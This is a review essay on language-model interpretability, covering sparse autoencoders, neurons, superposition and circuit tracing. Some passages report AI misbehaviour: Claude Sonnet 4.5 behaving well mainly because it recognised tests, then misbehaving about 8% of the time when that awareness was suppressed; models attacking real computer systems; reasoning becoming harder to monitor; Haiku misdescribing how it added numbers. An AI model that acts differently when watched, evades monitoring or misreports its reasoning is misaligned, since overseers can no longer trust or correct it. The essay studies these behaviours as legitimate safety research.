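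In experiments, researchers can avoid the damage by adding back the missing part of the activation, as Chanin and colleagues did. The model then behaves normally, but part of its computation runs through a remainder that no feature describes. The remainder might consist of many rare features that a larger dictionary would find. But critics of the strong feature hypothesis suspect that some of what the model represents does not consist of sparse directions, in which case a larger dictionary would still miss that part.

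### Tests on practical tasks

An imperfect dictionary might still beat simpler tools on some useful task. In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes built on dictionary features with ordinary probes on 113 datasets, under difficult conditions where interpretable features ought to help, such as very few examples or wrong labels. The dictionary probes did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods brought no consistent improvement.

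In March 2025, Google DeepMind's team reported a similar disappointment in detecting harmful requests. An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, even on types of prompt that differed from its training data. Probes restricted to a few dictionary features were clearly worse on those prompts. The team had predicted the opposite because it expected an interpretable classifier to be more robust. Results were also poor for unlearning, which means making a model forget selected knowledge.

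These comparisons favor ordinary probes, because the examples come with labels and a probe can use everything in the activation, including the part that the autoencoder discards. The case for dictionaries is stronger when nobody knows what to look for. Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded, using methods that included sparse autoencoders. Lepori and colleagues' "token count" features are another example, since nobody was looking for sentence length in the brain scans. In June 2026, Anthropic still called sparse autoencoders a valuable tool, although its natural language autoencoders are now an alternative for this kind of work.

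### Two laboratories change course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority in March 2025. In December, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had also stopped trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, a goal that still seemed far out of reach. The team would instead work directly on problems that matter for making artificial general intelligence go well.

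Nanda and colleagues spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and now think they made "significant tactical errors". They tried to lower the reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity without knowing how low the error had to be or what a partial improvement meant. They now want every project to have a proxy task, an objective test on which success would be real evidence of progress towards the final goal.

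Their main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, but largely because it had become better at recognising when it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction for awareness of being tested, the model showed misaligned behaviour about 8% of the time. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) stressed that this simple steering had worked better than more complex methods.

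The team can't rule out that ambitious reverse-engineering would succeed with more time and investment, and it does not claim that such work is useless or that others should stop. One commenter thought the new approach gave up too much. The commenter argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, so asking for a path to impact may steer people away from the most important discoveries. Another replied that nearly all progress comes from incremental work.

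Anthropic followed a year later. Its team had long aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's priorities had "shifted substantially" towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may soon reveal less, which makes tools that inspect activations directly more urgent. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The other main reason is that models have misbehaved in practice, for example by attacking real computer systems, and investigators need to know what led them to do it.

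These reasons for urgency would apply even if dictionary features were exactly the model's parts. The new programme also keeps some basic science, including work that describes a model's cognition at different levels of abstraction. So neither laboratory has concluded that models have no parts of their own to find. Researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire think those parts are the neurons. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (November 2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues argued for studying a model through its neurons instead of through "a learned proxy".

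## Neurons as the unit of analysis

Interpreting a language model through its neurons revives an older argument about the brain. In 1972, the physiologist Horace Barlow proposed a "neuron doctrine" for perception. He argued that what a person sees at any moment depends on a fairly small number of active high-level neurons out of a very large population, each signaling something about as complex as the meaning of a word. Critics often reduced this view to a "grandmother cell", a single neuron that responds only to one's grandmother, although Barlow expected several neurons to take part in any perception.

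In 2005, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded single neurons in patients who had electrodes in their brains ahead of epilepsy surgery, and found some that were very selective. One neuron responded to many different photographs of Jennifer Aniston. Another responded to Halle Berry, whether the patient saw a photograph, a drawing or her written name. Neuroscientists now call these concept cells, but they are not grandmother cells. The Aniston neuron also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*. The researchers later estimated that each concept cell probably responds to dozens of the things a person can recognise, and that a great many cells respond to each thing.

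This is still a distributed representation by the definition Hinton and his co-authors gave in 1986, because many units represent each item and each unit helps represent many items. So the dispute is mostly about how selective the units are and whether the items that share a unit are related.

### The superposition catastrophe

Connectionists argued that sharing units helps a network generalise. In 2014, Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues gave a reason for a network to use separate units instead. If a network has to hold two words in memory at once, the sum of their patterns may also be the sum of two other words' patterns, much as pairs of objects became ambiguous in Thorpe's dense code. This ambiguity is called the superposition catastrophe. "Superposition" here only means adding patterns together, as it did for Smolensky. Using one unit per word would avoid the ambiguity.

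Bowers and colleagues trained a recurrent network to hold several words at once over the same set of units. The network developed units that each responded to a single letter or word, and it developed more of them when it had to hold more words together. They suggested that the brain has selective cells because it also has to hold several things at once.

The toy model of superposition avoids the catastrophe because its features rarely occur together. Language models must represent many more features at once. The 2014 result is therefore a reason to expect some selective neurons in a language model, but their number has to be measured.

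### The cat-and-car neuron

Many interpretability researchers stopped using neurons as the unit of analysis because of findings in image models. In 2020, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues described a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. They also described a circuit in which a car detector connected to several neurons in the next layer that mainly detected dogs. They concluded that the network stored "car" in a combination of unrelated neurons, from which later neurons could recover it, and called this superposition.

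Cammarata, who now works with Tigges at Goodfire, withdrew that conclusion in October 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he writes that no later neuron reads the combination, so nothing was hidden there. He also knows of no other published circuit of this kind. He attributes most apparent polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron's range grows by small, reasonable steps. For example, one language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think the neuron had two unrelated functions.

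His main evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret. After he made architectural changes that help deep layers learn, without changing the model's size or training data, 99–100% of them were. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broad concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for particular kinds. This shift from broad to fine distinctions as size increased resembles the one Rogers and McClelland found during training. If networks that run short of neurons gave unrelated features to the same neuron, as the toy network did, the small versions should have mixed unrelated features the most, but they did not.

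The comparison across sizes is good evidence about this one model, although it depends on what counts as easy to interpret. Cammarata presents the essay as an informal working hypothesis. Neurons do not work equally well in every model. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that for AlexNet, another early image model, principal components gave more complete and understandable explanations than neurons did. That result, too, might be due to an outdated architecture.

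The essay attracted attention outside the field. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work while OpenAI was discussing acquiring or partnering with Goodfire.

Three claims about language models are easy to confuse: that a model needs only a few of its neurons for a given prediction, that each neuron has one meaning, and that MLP layers contain no superposition. Evidence for one does not automatically support the others. For example, a model could need few neurons at a time even if every neuron had several unrelated functions on different texts.

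### How few neurons a prediction needs

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared neurons with dictionary features on a grammar task. Llama 3.1 8B reads a phrase such as "The secretaries near the cars" and should prefer "have" to "has". Let $m$ be the difference between the scores that the model gives to the right and wrong verbs. To test a set of neurons $C$, the researchers fixed every other neuron at its average and calculated

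$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m(M)$ is the difference for the intact model and $m(\varnothing)$ is the difference with all the neurons fixed. If these are 5 and 0 and the chosen neurons alone give 4.5, the faithfulness is 0.9. They also did the reverse, fixing only the neurons in $C$. If $C$ contains everything that matters, the same formula should then give a value near 0.

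About 200 of the model's 458,752 neurons (32 layers of 14,336 each) came close to a perfect score on both tests. Circuits built from sparse autoencoder features were no smaller for the same performance.

Earlier comparisons had favoured autoencoders, and Arora and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that researchers had usually taken the coordinates of an MLP layer's output as their "neurons". That output goes into the residual stream, where the coordinates are arbitrary. Using the activations inside the layer made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The other reason is the method for choosing neurons. Ablating every neuron separately would take too long, so researchers estimate each neuron's effect as

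$$\big(v(x) - v(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v},$$

where $v(x)$ is the neuron's activation on the original text and $v(x')$ its activation on the same text with a singular subject changed to a plural one, or the reverse. The derivative measures how much $m$ responds to a small change in the activation. It can be misleading in a deep network, because the response to a small change may differ from the response to a large one. The new method calculates the derivative after replacing each nonlinear step with a linear approximation fitted to that text. It needs one pass back through the network, where the previous method used ten, and it found better circuits.

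Arora and colleagues also used neurons to trace how the model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, an example other researchers had studied with transcoders. But they think a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

People had chosen these tasks in advance, and grammar might be unusually well suited to analysis in terms of neurons. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched for groups of neurons without choosing tasks first. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million texts and listed the five neurons in each layer that seemed to affect the next-token prediction most. They then linked neurons that appeared on the same lists more often than chance would predict, and used software to divide the resulting network into groups.

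To test a group of neurons on new texts, they removed it and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 if nothing changes. Then they kept the group, removed nearly all the other neurons in the same layers, and measured the change again. A group passed if the first change was large, the second was small, and the layers mattered to the prediction.

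One group of six neurons, spread across six layers, promotes words that start with a vowel after "an". Given "Diagnostic services play an", the model predicts "essential". Without the six neurons, it predicts "crucial". Across 8,000 texts ending in "an", removing the group gave a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping only these six and four others that are important on most texts, and removing the remaining 86,006 neurons in the six layers, gave a median of 0.053.

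Removing any one of the six neurons had almost no effect on a sample of texts where the group had passed the tests, even though one of them could produce most of the group's effect alone. A researcher who removed neurons one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered. Hinton and his co-authors' small word network was similarly robust. But other groups can be fragile. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

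Groups of at most 128 neurons could explain the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new texts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. For at least twelve layers, the figure was 3.3%. These explanations are partial and cover a minority of predictions, and many concern fixed phrases or the suppression of particular words. The method covers only the last token of a text, so it would miss groups that work across several positions. The remaining texts may involve small groups that the method missed, or computations that do not depend on small groups.

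Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity across the whole model instead of behaviour by behaviour. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. On every token, they kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the model's prediction loss by 2.9%.

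### Larger models use a smaller share but a larger number

The 2.9% figure comes from a single model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, turned the test around by fixing the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and asking how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it had to keep rose by a factor of about $36 \times 21.5/37.9 \approx 20$. The number rose in all four families of dense models, which have no experts:

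| Family | Model sizes | Neurons kept per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The reply also corrects the original figure of 7.8%. Goodfire's model has a shared expert that runs on every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. When the shared expert's neurons are included, the model kept about 18% of the neurons that were active under their rule. If all the neurons are ranked together, it needs 12% to stay within the same loss, which is still sparse, though less so than the original figure.

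200 neurons are enough for a verb, while a model needs 286,000 for a token, because the two tests measure different things. Arora and colleagues looked only at the difference between two forms of the same verb, so anything that affects both forms equally cancels out. The token test uses the loss, which depends on the probability of the correct token among all possible ones. Neurons are therefore sparse enough for narrow questions, but a full account of one prediction by a large model would still be too long for anyone to read.

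A 2.9% rise in loss may still matter. As with sparse autoencoder reconstructions, a small rise can be equivalent to a large cut in training compute, and it can hide greater damage to abilities that few texts require.

### Whether a neuron has one meaning

In the gated MLPs of newer models, a neuron compares the stream with two sets of weights, which give two numbers, $g$ and $u$. Its activation is

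$$a = \sigma(g)\,u,$$

where $\sigma(g)$ is close to $g$ when $g$ is large and positive, and close to zero when $g$ is very negative. The activation is therefore strongly positive when $g$ and $u$ are both large, and strongly negative when $g$ is large and $u$ is very negative. These two conditions correspond to two nearly perpendicular directions in the stream, so a neuron can respond to one thing with a positive activation and to something quite different with a negative one. Researchers call the two signs the neuron's poles and interpret each separately. This removes some apparent polysemanticity without any learned dictionary, but it also doubles the number of units to explain.

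Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, often alongside minor related ones. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI could explain only about 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, even by its most generous measure. The models, tools and criteria have changed since then, so comparing the two figures does not show how much of the improvement comes from the models themselves.

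He warns that the estimate depends on what counts as one thing and on how weak an activation must be before researchers ignore it. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its other responses seemed unrelated at first because his tool analyzed only the preceding words. He then noticed that the neuron was often detecting that "boat" would come next.

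Tigges and colleagues tried to define "one thing" more precisely by looking at what a neuron does. For each strong activation, they traced which earlier neurons had caused it and which later neurons it affected, then grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

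They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron, and tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A judge could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron, when the alternatives were random texts.
- Replacing the neuron's strong activations with ones predicted from its description repaired 73% of the damage from ablating it, measured against the most that could be repaired.
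- Texts written from the description activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The first result is the weakest, because random texts make easy alternatives, as they did for the neuron labelled "stop". The third is more convincing, because a label that missed the main cause of a neuron's activity would be unlikely to lead to record activations. However, it concerns only the strongest activations, and the description could still be wrong about weaker ones.

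*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) used an automated test of whether the texts that activate a neuron or a transcoder feature share a theme. Neurons scored about the same as transcoder features when the test used only the strongest activations. When it sampled from the full range, neurons' scores fell noticeably further than those of transcoder features, and a neuron's weaker activations formed several separate clusters. *NeuronScope* (2026) starts from the same observation and uses a team of AI agents to write several meanings for a neuron instead of one. Tigges and colleagues would reply that strong activations have most of the influence on later layers. Whether a neuron has one meaning therefore depends partly on how much its weak activations contribute.

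The choice of texts may matter as much. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that interpretability researchers want to predict how a model will behave in unseen situations. The paper suggests harder tests, such as nonsense, jailbreaks and patterns that the model can learn only from the prompt. A neuron that seems to have one meaning in ordinary text might do something else in those cases.

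In a mixture-of-experts model, a neuron processes only the tokens that the router sends to its expert, so it may look selective because the router has already sorted the tokens. inneratom-ai checked this in two models by sorting the tokens with a standard clustering method instead, and the neurons looked almost as selective as they had with the router's sorting. Nobody has yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token is being routed.

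A neuron's output can also be simpler than its inputs. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active for both the author of the fourth Gospel and the password-cracking tool John the Ripper. The neuron looks polysemantic from its inputs, but in both cases it makes the model more likely to predict "John". An automated description of the neuron's inputs did not mention this.

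Neurons chosen for both their inputs and their outputs have some practical value. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that such neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering with them worked about as well as steering with trained methods.

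### Many transcoder features are neurons

If neurons were the wrong units, a transcoder should learn features that differ from them. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the features of 13 public transcoders with the neurons of the layers those transcoders imitate. They called a feature a "neuron feature" if both its reading and its writing direction closely matched those of one neuron. In the later layers of most models, neuron features were a minority of the dictionary but accounted for about half or more of all feature activity.

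They also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights, a test on which sparse autoencoders had done poorly. In most settings, more than half of the features that appeared in both dictionaries were neuron features. Enlarging the dictionary from 32,000 to a million features raised the number of shared features only from about 9,800 to 22,000. The layer has 10,240 neurons, each with two poles, for a total of 20,480 poles.

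Features also matched neurons in two familiar cases. In Gemma 3 4B, seven of eight features that track the position in a line followed the activity of a single neuron. Gurnee and colleagues' character-count features might do the same if someone compared them with neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, most of the transcoder features that write the result of an addition matched neurons that Feucht and colleagues had found. Ablating those features reduced addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

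This is good evidence that transcoders rediscover many neurons, but weaker evidence that the other features are meaningless. In one type of transcoder, many of the other features had hardly moved from their random starting directions, which suggests that they had learned little. But when the features started at neuron directions instead, the share that ended up fairly close to a neuron rose from 11% to 92%, so resemblance to neurons depends partly on where training begins.

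### Whether superposition is absent

Even if every neuron had one meaning, a model could still have superposition. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks that models compress features in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. She gives four reasons:

- Superposition everywhere would cause too much interference.
- The stream has much more need of compression.
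- Correcting the errors would probably cost more than it is worth.
- A Goodfire method for splitting a model's weights into parts found fewer active parts in the MLP layers than there are neurons.

The first reason is close to Bowers and colleagues' explanation for selective cells. The second follows from the design of a transformer, in which every layer's neurons write to the same stream. Llama-3.1-8B has 112 neurons for every dimension of its stream. If even a tenth of them wrote separate features, the stream would have to hold about eleven times as many features as dimensions. Clean neurons would therefore make superposition in the stream more likely, unless most neurons write the same features as other neurons, as the six neurons for "an" partly do.

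Hänni and colleagues showed by construction that superposition among the neurons is possible in theory. But they built their MLP layer by hand, and training may not produce one like it. Linsefors's fourth reason also depends on the method behind it, which would find too few parts if it missed rare features.

Shone and Dunlap have more direct evidence. A neuron always writes along the same vector, so if it served two unrelated features, it would probably add something for both whenever it was active. The researchers read the vectors with the J-lens, an Anthropic tool that translates a direction into the words it makes a model more likely to use. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This counts against the simplest kind of superposition in MLP layers. It is less informative about features spread thinly over many neurons, because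 each neuron's share might be too small for the J-lens to detect.

Some features of that kind may exist. When Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for 1,500 common two-word phrases in Gemma 3 4B, the best transcoder feature was most active on the right phrase 75.6% of the time, while the best neuron almost never was. Neurons in a mixture-of-experts model, which has many more neurons, matched 20.1% of the phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether Gemma represents the phrases or the transcoder merely found them in the text.

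Their clearest case is a prompt that asks Gemma 3 4B to translate the Russian word for "red". Three polysemantic neurons are active in layer 22, where no single neuron stands for red. Transcoder features, each combining two to four neurons, separate "red" from the neurons' other meanings. This is the kind of case that learned features were supposed to handle, though one example cannot show how common it is. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the need to move beyond single neurons as the field's consensus. That is probably too strong now for narrow behaviours such as verb agreement and addition, where researchers have found small groups of neurons responsible for the behaviour.

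## Circuits: how features and weights combine into a computation

Researchers can know which neurons or features a model uses for a task without knowing how it does the task. If features for Dallas, Texas and Austin are all active, the model may have identified the state and then its capital, or it may have associated the two cities directly. To find out which, researchers have to trace how these features affect one another.

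### Circuits as subgraphs

Researchers treat a model as a graph. Its nodes are components such as neurons, attention heads or dictionary features, and an edge joins two nodes if one directly affects the other. A circuit is a subgraph, usually small, that accounts for a particular behaviour. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) explains why MLP layers make detailed circuits hard to find. A dictionary feature typically combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so a circuit that passes through those neurons can become too large to handle.

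Faithfulness, the measure that Arora and colleagues used for neurons, shows whether a proposed circuit can produce the behaviour by itself. It is 1 if the circuit alone scores as well as the whole model. Completeness concerns whether anything is missing. The simple test is to remove the circuit and check that the behaviour disappears. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues proposed a stricter one, in which the researcher removes some of the circuit's nodes, $K$, from both the circuit $C$ and the whole model $M$. If $m(S)$ is the score when only the nodes in $S$ work normally, the difference

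$$\big|\,m(C \setminus K) - m(M \setminus K)\,\big|$$

should be small for every choice of $K$.

Suppose a model has two nodes, A and B, that can each detect a plural subject, and a third node, D, that uses this information to choose the verb. The score is 4 if D and at least one of the detectors work, and 0 otherwise. The circuit {A, D} scores 4, so its faithfulness is 1. Removing it leaves only B, which scores 0, so the circuit also passes the simple test of completeness. But removing A from both the circuit and the whole model lowers the circuit's score to 0, while the model still scores 4. This difference shows that the circuit is missing B.

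Wang and colleagues identified 26 attention heads that GPT-2 Small uses to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". When they ablated the heads that copy the name, backup heads took over much of the copying.

### Interactive activation

In 1981, James McClelland and David Rumelhart published a model of reading called the interactive activation model. They set every connection by hand, so its circuit was known from the start. The model was meant to explain why people recognise a briefly flashed letter better in a word than on its own. It has units for the strokes that make up letters, for letters in each of four positions, and for about 1,200 four-letter words. Each letter unit excites the units for words that have that letter in the same position and inhibits the other word units. Word units inhibit one another and excite the units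 for their own letters.

Suppose that a smudge covers part of the last letter of "work", so that it could be a K or an R. Let W, O and R have an activation of 0.5 in the first three positions, and K and R an activation of 0.3 each in the last. With the strengths that McClelland and Rumelhart chose, a letter adds 0.07 times its activation to a word that fits and subtracts 0.04 times its activation from a word that doesn't. "Work" therefore receives

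$$0.07\,(0.5+0.5+0.5+0.3) - 0.04\,(0.3) = 0.114,$$

while "word" receives 0.081 and "wear" only 0.004. "Work" takes the lead, inhibits its rivals and excites K, which then beats R although the strokes fitted both equally well.

The model also accounts for people's success in identifying letters in invented words such as "mave". The units for "have", "gave", "save" and "made" all become slightly active and support the letters in "mave". The model does this without a unit for "mave" or a rule about which strings are pronounceable. This illustrates the thesis that knowledge lies in the connections, even though the model's word units are a local code.

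Tracing a circuit is harder in a transformer because nobody chose its connections. Activity in a transformer also flows only from earlier layers to later ones, whereas letter and word units in the 1981 model excite each other until the network settles.

### From a prompt to an attribution graph

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) makes the problem manageable by studying one prompt at a time. It first replaces the model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder. Each transcoder feature reads from the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. One feature can therefore replace a chain of near-identical features in successive layers. In an 18-layer test model, the replacement predicted the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts, which excluded prompts where the original's prediction was very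 confident.

A replacement that is wrong half the time would be a poor guide, so the researchers correct it for the prompt they are studying. At each layer they add an error term containing what the transcoder missed. They also freeze the attention weights and the normalisation at their values in the original model. These corrections guarantee that the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

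With everything else frozen, each feature's input is a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The contribution of a source $s$ to a target $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s\to t}$ measures how much of what it writes reaches the direction that the target reads. If a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 4 and its weight to a "Texas" feature is 0.5, it adds 2 to the input of "Texas". These contributions are the edges of the attribution graph. Its nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the possible outputs.

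Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They ignore the signs of the edges and rescale them so that each node's incoming edges sum to 1. If $P$ is the matrix of these values, the total influence of each node on every other is

$$P + P^2 + P^3 + \cdots = (I-P)^{-1} - I.$$

The first term covers direct edges, the second covers paths of two steps, and so on. If "Texas" provides 60% of the input to "say Austin", and "Dallas" provides 50% of the input to "Texas", the path through "Texas" gives "Dallas" an influence of 0.3 on "say Austin". A direct edge of 0.1 from "Dallas" to "say Austin" would raise the total to 0.4. The researchers keep only the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output, which typically removes nine nodes in ten and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. They then group related features by hand.

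The graph is a hypothesis about the replacement model, so the last step is to test it on the original model. The researchers suppress or amplify a group of features and check whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts. Changes in the model's answer are better evidence than changes in other features, because some of the feature changes follow automatically from how the researchers intervene.

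### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The graph also has a path from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypasses "Texas".

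Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left the "say a capital" features largely unaffected, and the model named the capitals of other states. Suppressing "say a capital" instead made the model give answers that were not capitals. In the most convincing test, the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from the same question about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento" although the prompt still contained "Dallas", which an association between Dallas and Austin alone would not explain.

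The graph resembles the interactive activation model in that several sources each add some support for an answer. The resemblance is even closer for addition. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, one path estimates that the sum is near 92, another computes that it ends in 5, and together they favour 95. When asked how it got the answer, Haiku instead described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

The path for the last digit needs an intermediate step, for the same reason that units for single letters could not accept "wig" and "leg" while rejecting "weg" and "lig". If a feature adds up one contribution from each number and is active for both 1+4 and 2+3, it must also be active for 1+3 or 2+4, so it cannot detect a sum of 5 in one step. Haiku's intermediate features are for particular pairs of digits, such as a 6 and a 9, and they activate features for the last digit of the sum.

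### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues tested whether a language model, which produces one token at a time, plans a rhyme before writing a line of poetry or looks for one only at the last word. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

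The researchers suppressed these features and added one for "green". Among the positions they tried, this changed the last word only at the line break. The planned word also influenced the words before it. The "rabbit" features promoted "like", which leads into the comparison with a rabbit, and suppressing them changed the wording to suit "habit". In a sample of 25 poems, adding features for "rabbit" or "green" made the model end the line with that word 70% of the time. One line about "the peaceful night" became "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

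The interventions show that features at the line break can determine how a line ends. They don't show how often the model plans without intervention. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the planned word.

The researchers got a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those accounts cover only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. They selected the published cases from these successes. The method has also worked for others, and Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduce a collection of replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations.

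### What the graphs leave out

The error terms make the replacement's output correct, but nobody can interpret them, and they have no incoming edges in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a request for malware, written in scrambled spelling, that Haiku refuses. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words are error terms, so the graph cannot show what led to the refusal.

Frozen attention hides another part of the computation. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later reaches the word "Aunt" again, the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came just before it. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows that the model copied the letter beside 1945, but not how it recognised 1945 as correct. *Tracing Attention Computation Through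 Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to explain attention through pairs of features. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* describes a method that traces the causes of attention without a replacement model.

The graphs also show only active features, which is a serious gap if inhibition matters as much as it did in McClelland and Rumelhart's work. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and features for familiar names such as Michael Jordan suppress them. To explain why the model answers a question or makes something up, a researcher has to know what kept those features inactive.

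Ameisen and colleagues tried to read the weights between features directly, without looking at individual prompts, as one can in the 1981 model. They found many strong connections that made no sense. Millions of features share the residual stream, so two features that are never active together can still have a large weight between them.

### Circuits that skip steps

Even a transcoder that reproduces every output may compute it differently. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, argue that the training objective encourages this. They built a two-layer network by hand, so that they knew its circuit exactly. It has four inputs, each $+1$ or $-1$, and detects whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$. Four neurons in the first layer compute

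$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1),$$

and a neuron in the second layer subtracts 1 from their sum and applies another ReLU. Each pair that differs contributes 1, so the last neuron is active only if both pairs do.

The cross-layer transcoder reproduced this network perfectly without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features formed a lookup table of input combinations and wrote the final answer directly. A circuit drawn from it would show one step where the network takes two. Ordinary transcoders, one per layer, recovered both steps.

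The sparsity penalty explains the difference, because it depends on the combined length of everything a feature writes. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of $N$ layers has a combined length of $\sqrt N$, while $N$ separate features that each write one such vector have a total length of $N$. Once an early feature is active, having it also write a later result therefore adds less to the penalty than activating another feature in the later layer.

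In GPT-2 Small, the cross-layer transcoder used more than three times as many features in the first layer as in later ones, while single-layer transcoders used similar numbers throughout. The two kinds also led to different explanations of how Gemma 2 2B predicts the word "sell" in the MIT software licence. The single-layer transcoders had features for lists of present-tense verbs, which were also active in other texts, and suppressing them changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling". Lange and colleagues found no counterpart to these features in the cross-layer transcoder, whose graph made the prediction look purely memorised.

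The toy network has only 16 possible inputs, which makes a lookup table unusually easy to learn. Lange and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody knows the true circuit in Gemma, so the intermediate step could be an artefact of the single-layer transcoders. Still, their argument predicts missing steps, and Ameisen and colleagues had already noticed that a chain of features for Copenhagen and Denmark disappeared from the cross-layer graph. In the Dallas example, a bias towards shortcuts would not produce the step through Texas, and the swap to California supports that step independently. The direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin" is more doubtful, because the penalty favours such paths.

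### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition divides up the model's own weights instead of using a replacement network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) requires that the parts add up to the original weights, that the model need as few of them as possible on any one input, and that each part be as simple as possible. The basic unit is therefore a piece of the weights that performs some small task, wherever it lies in the network.

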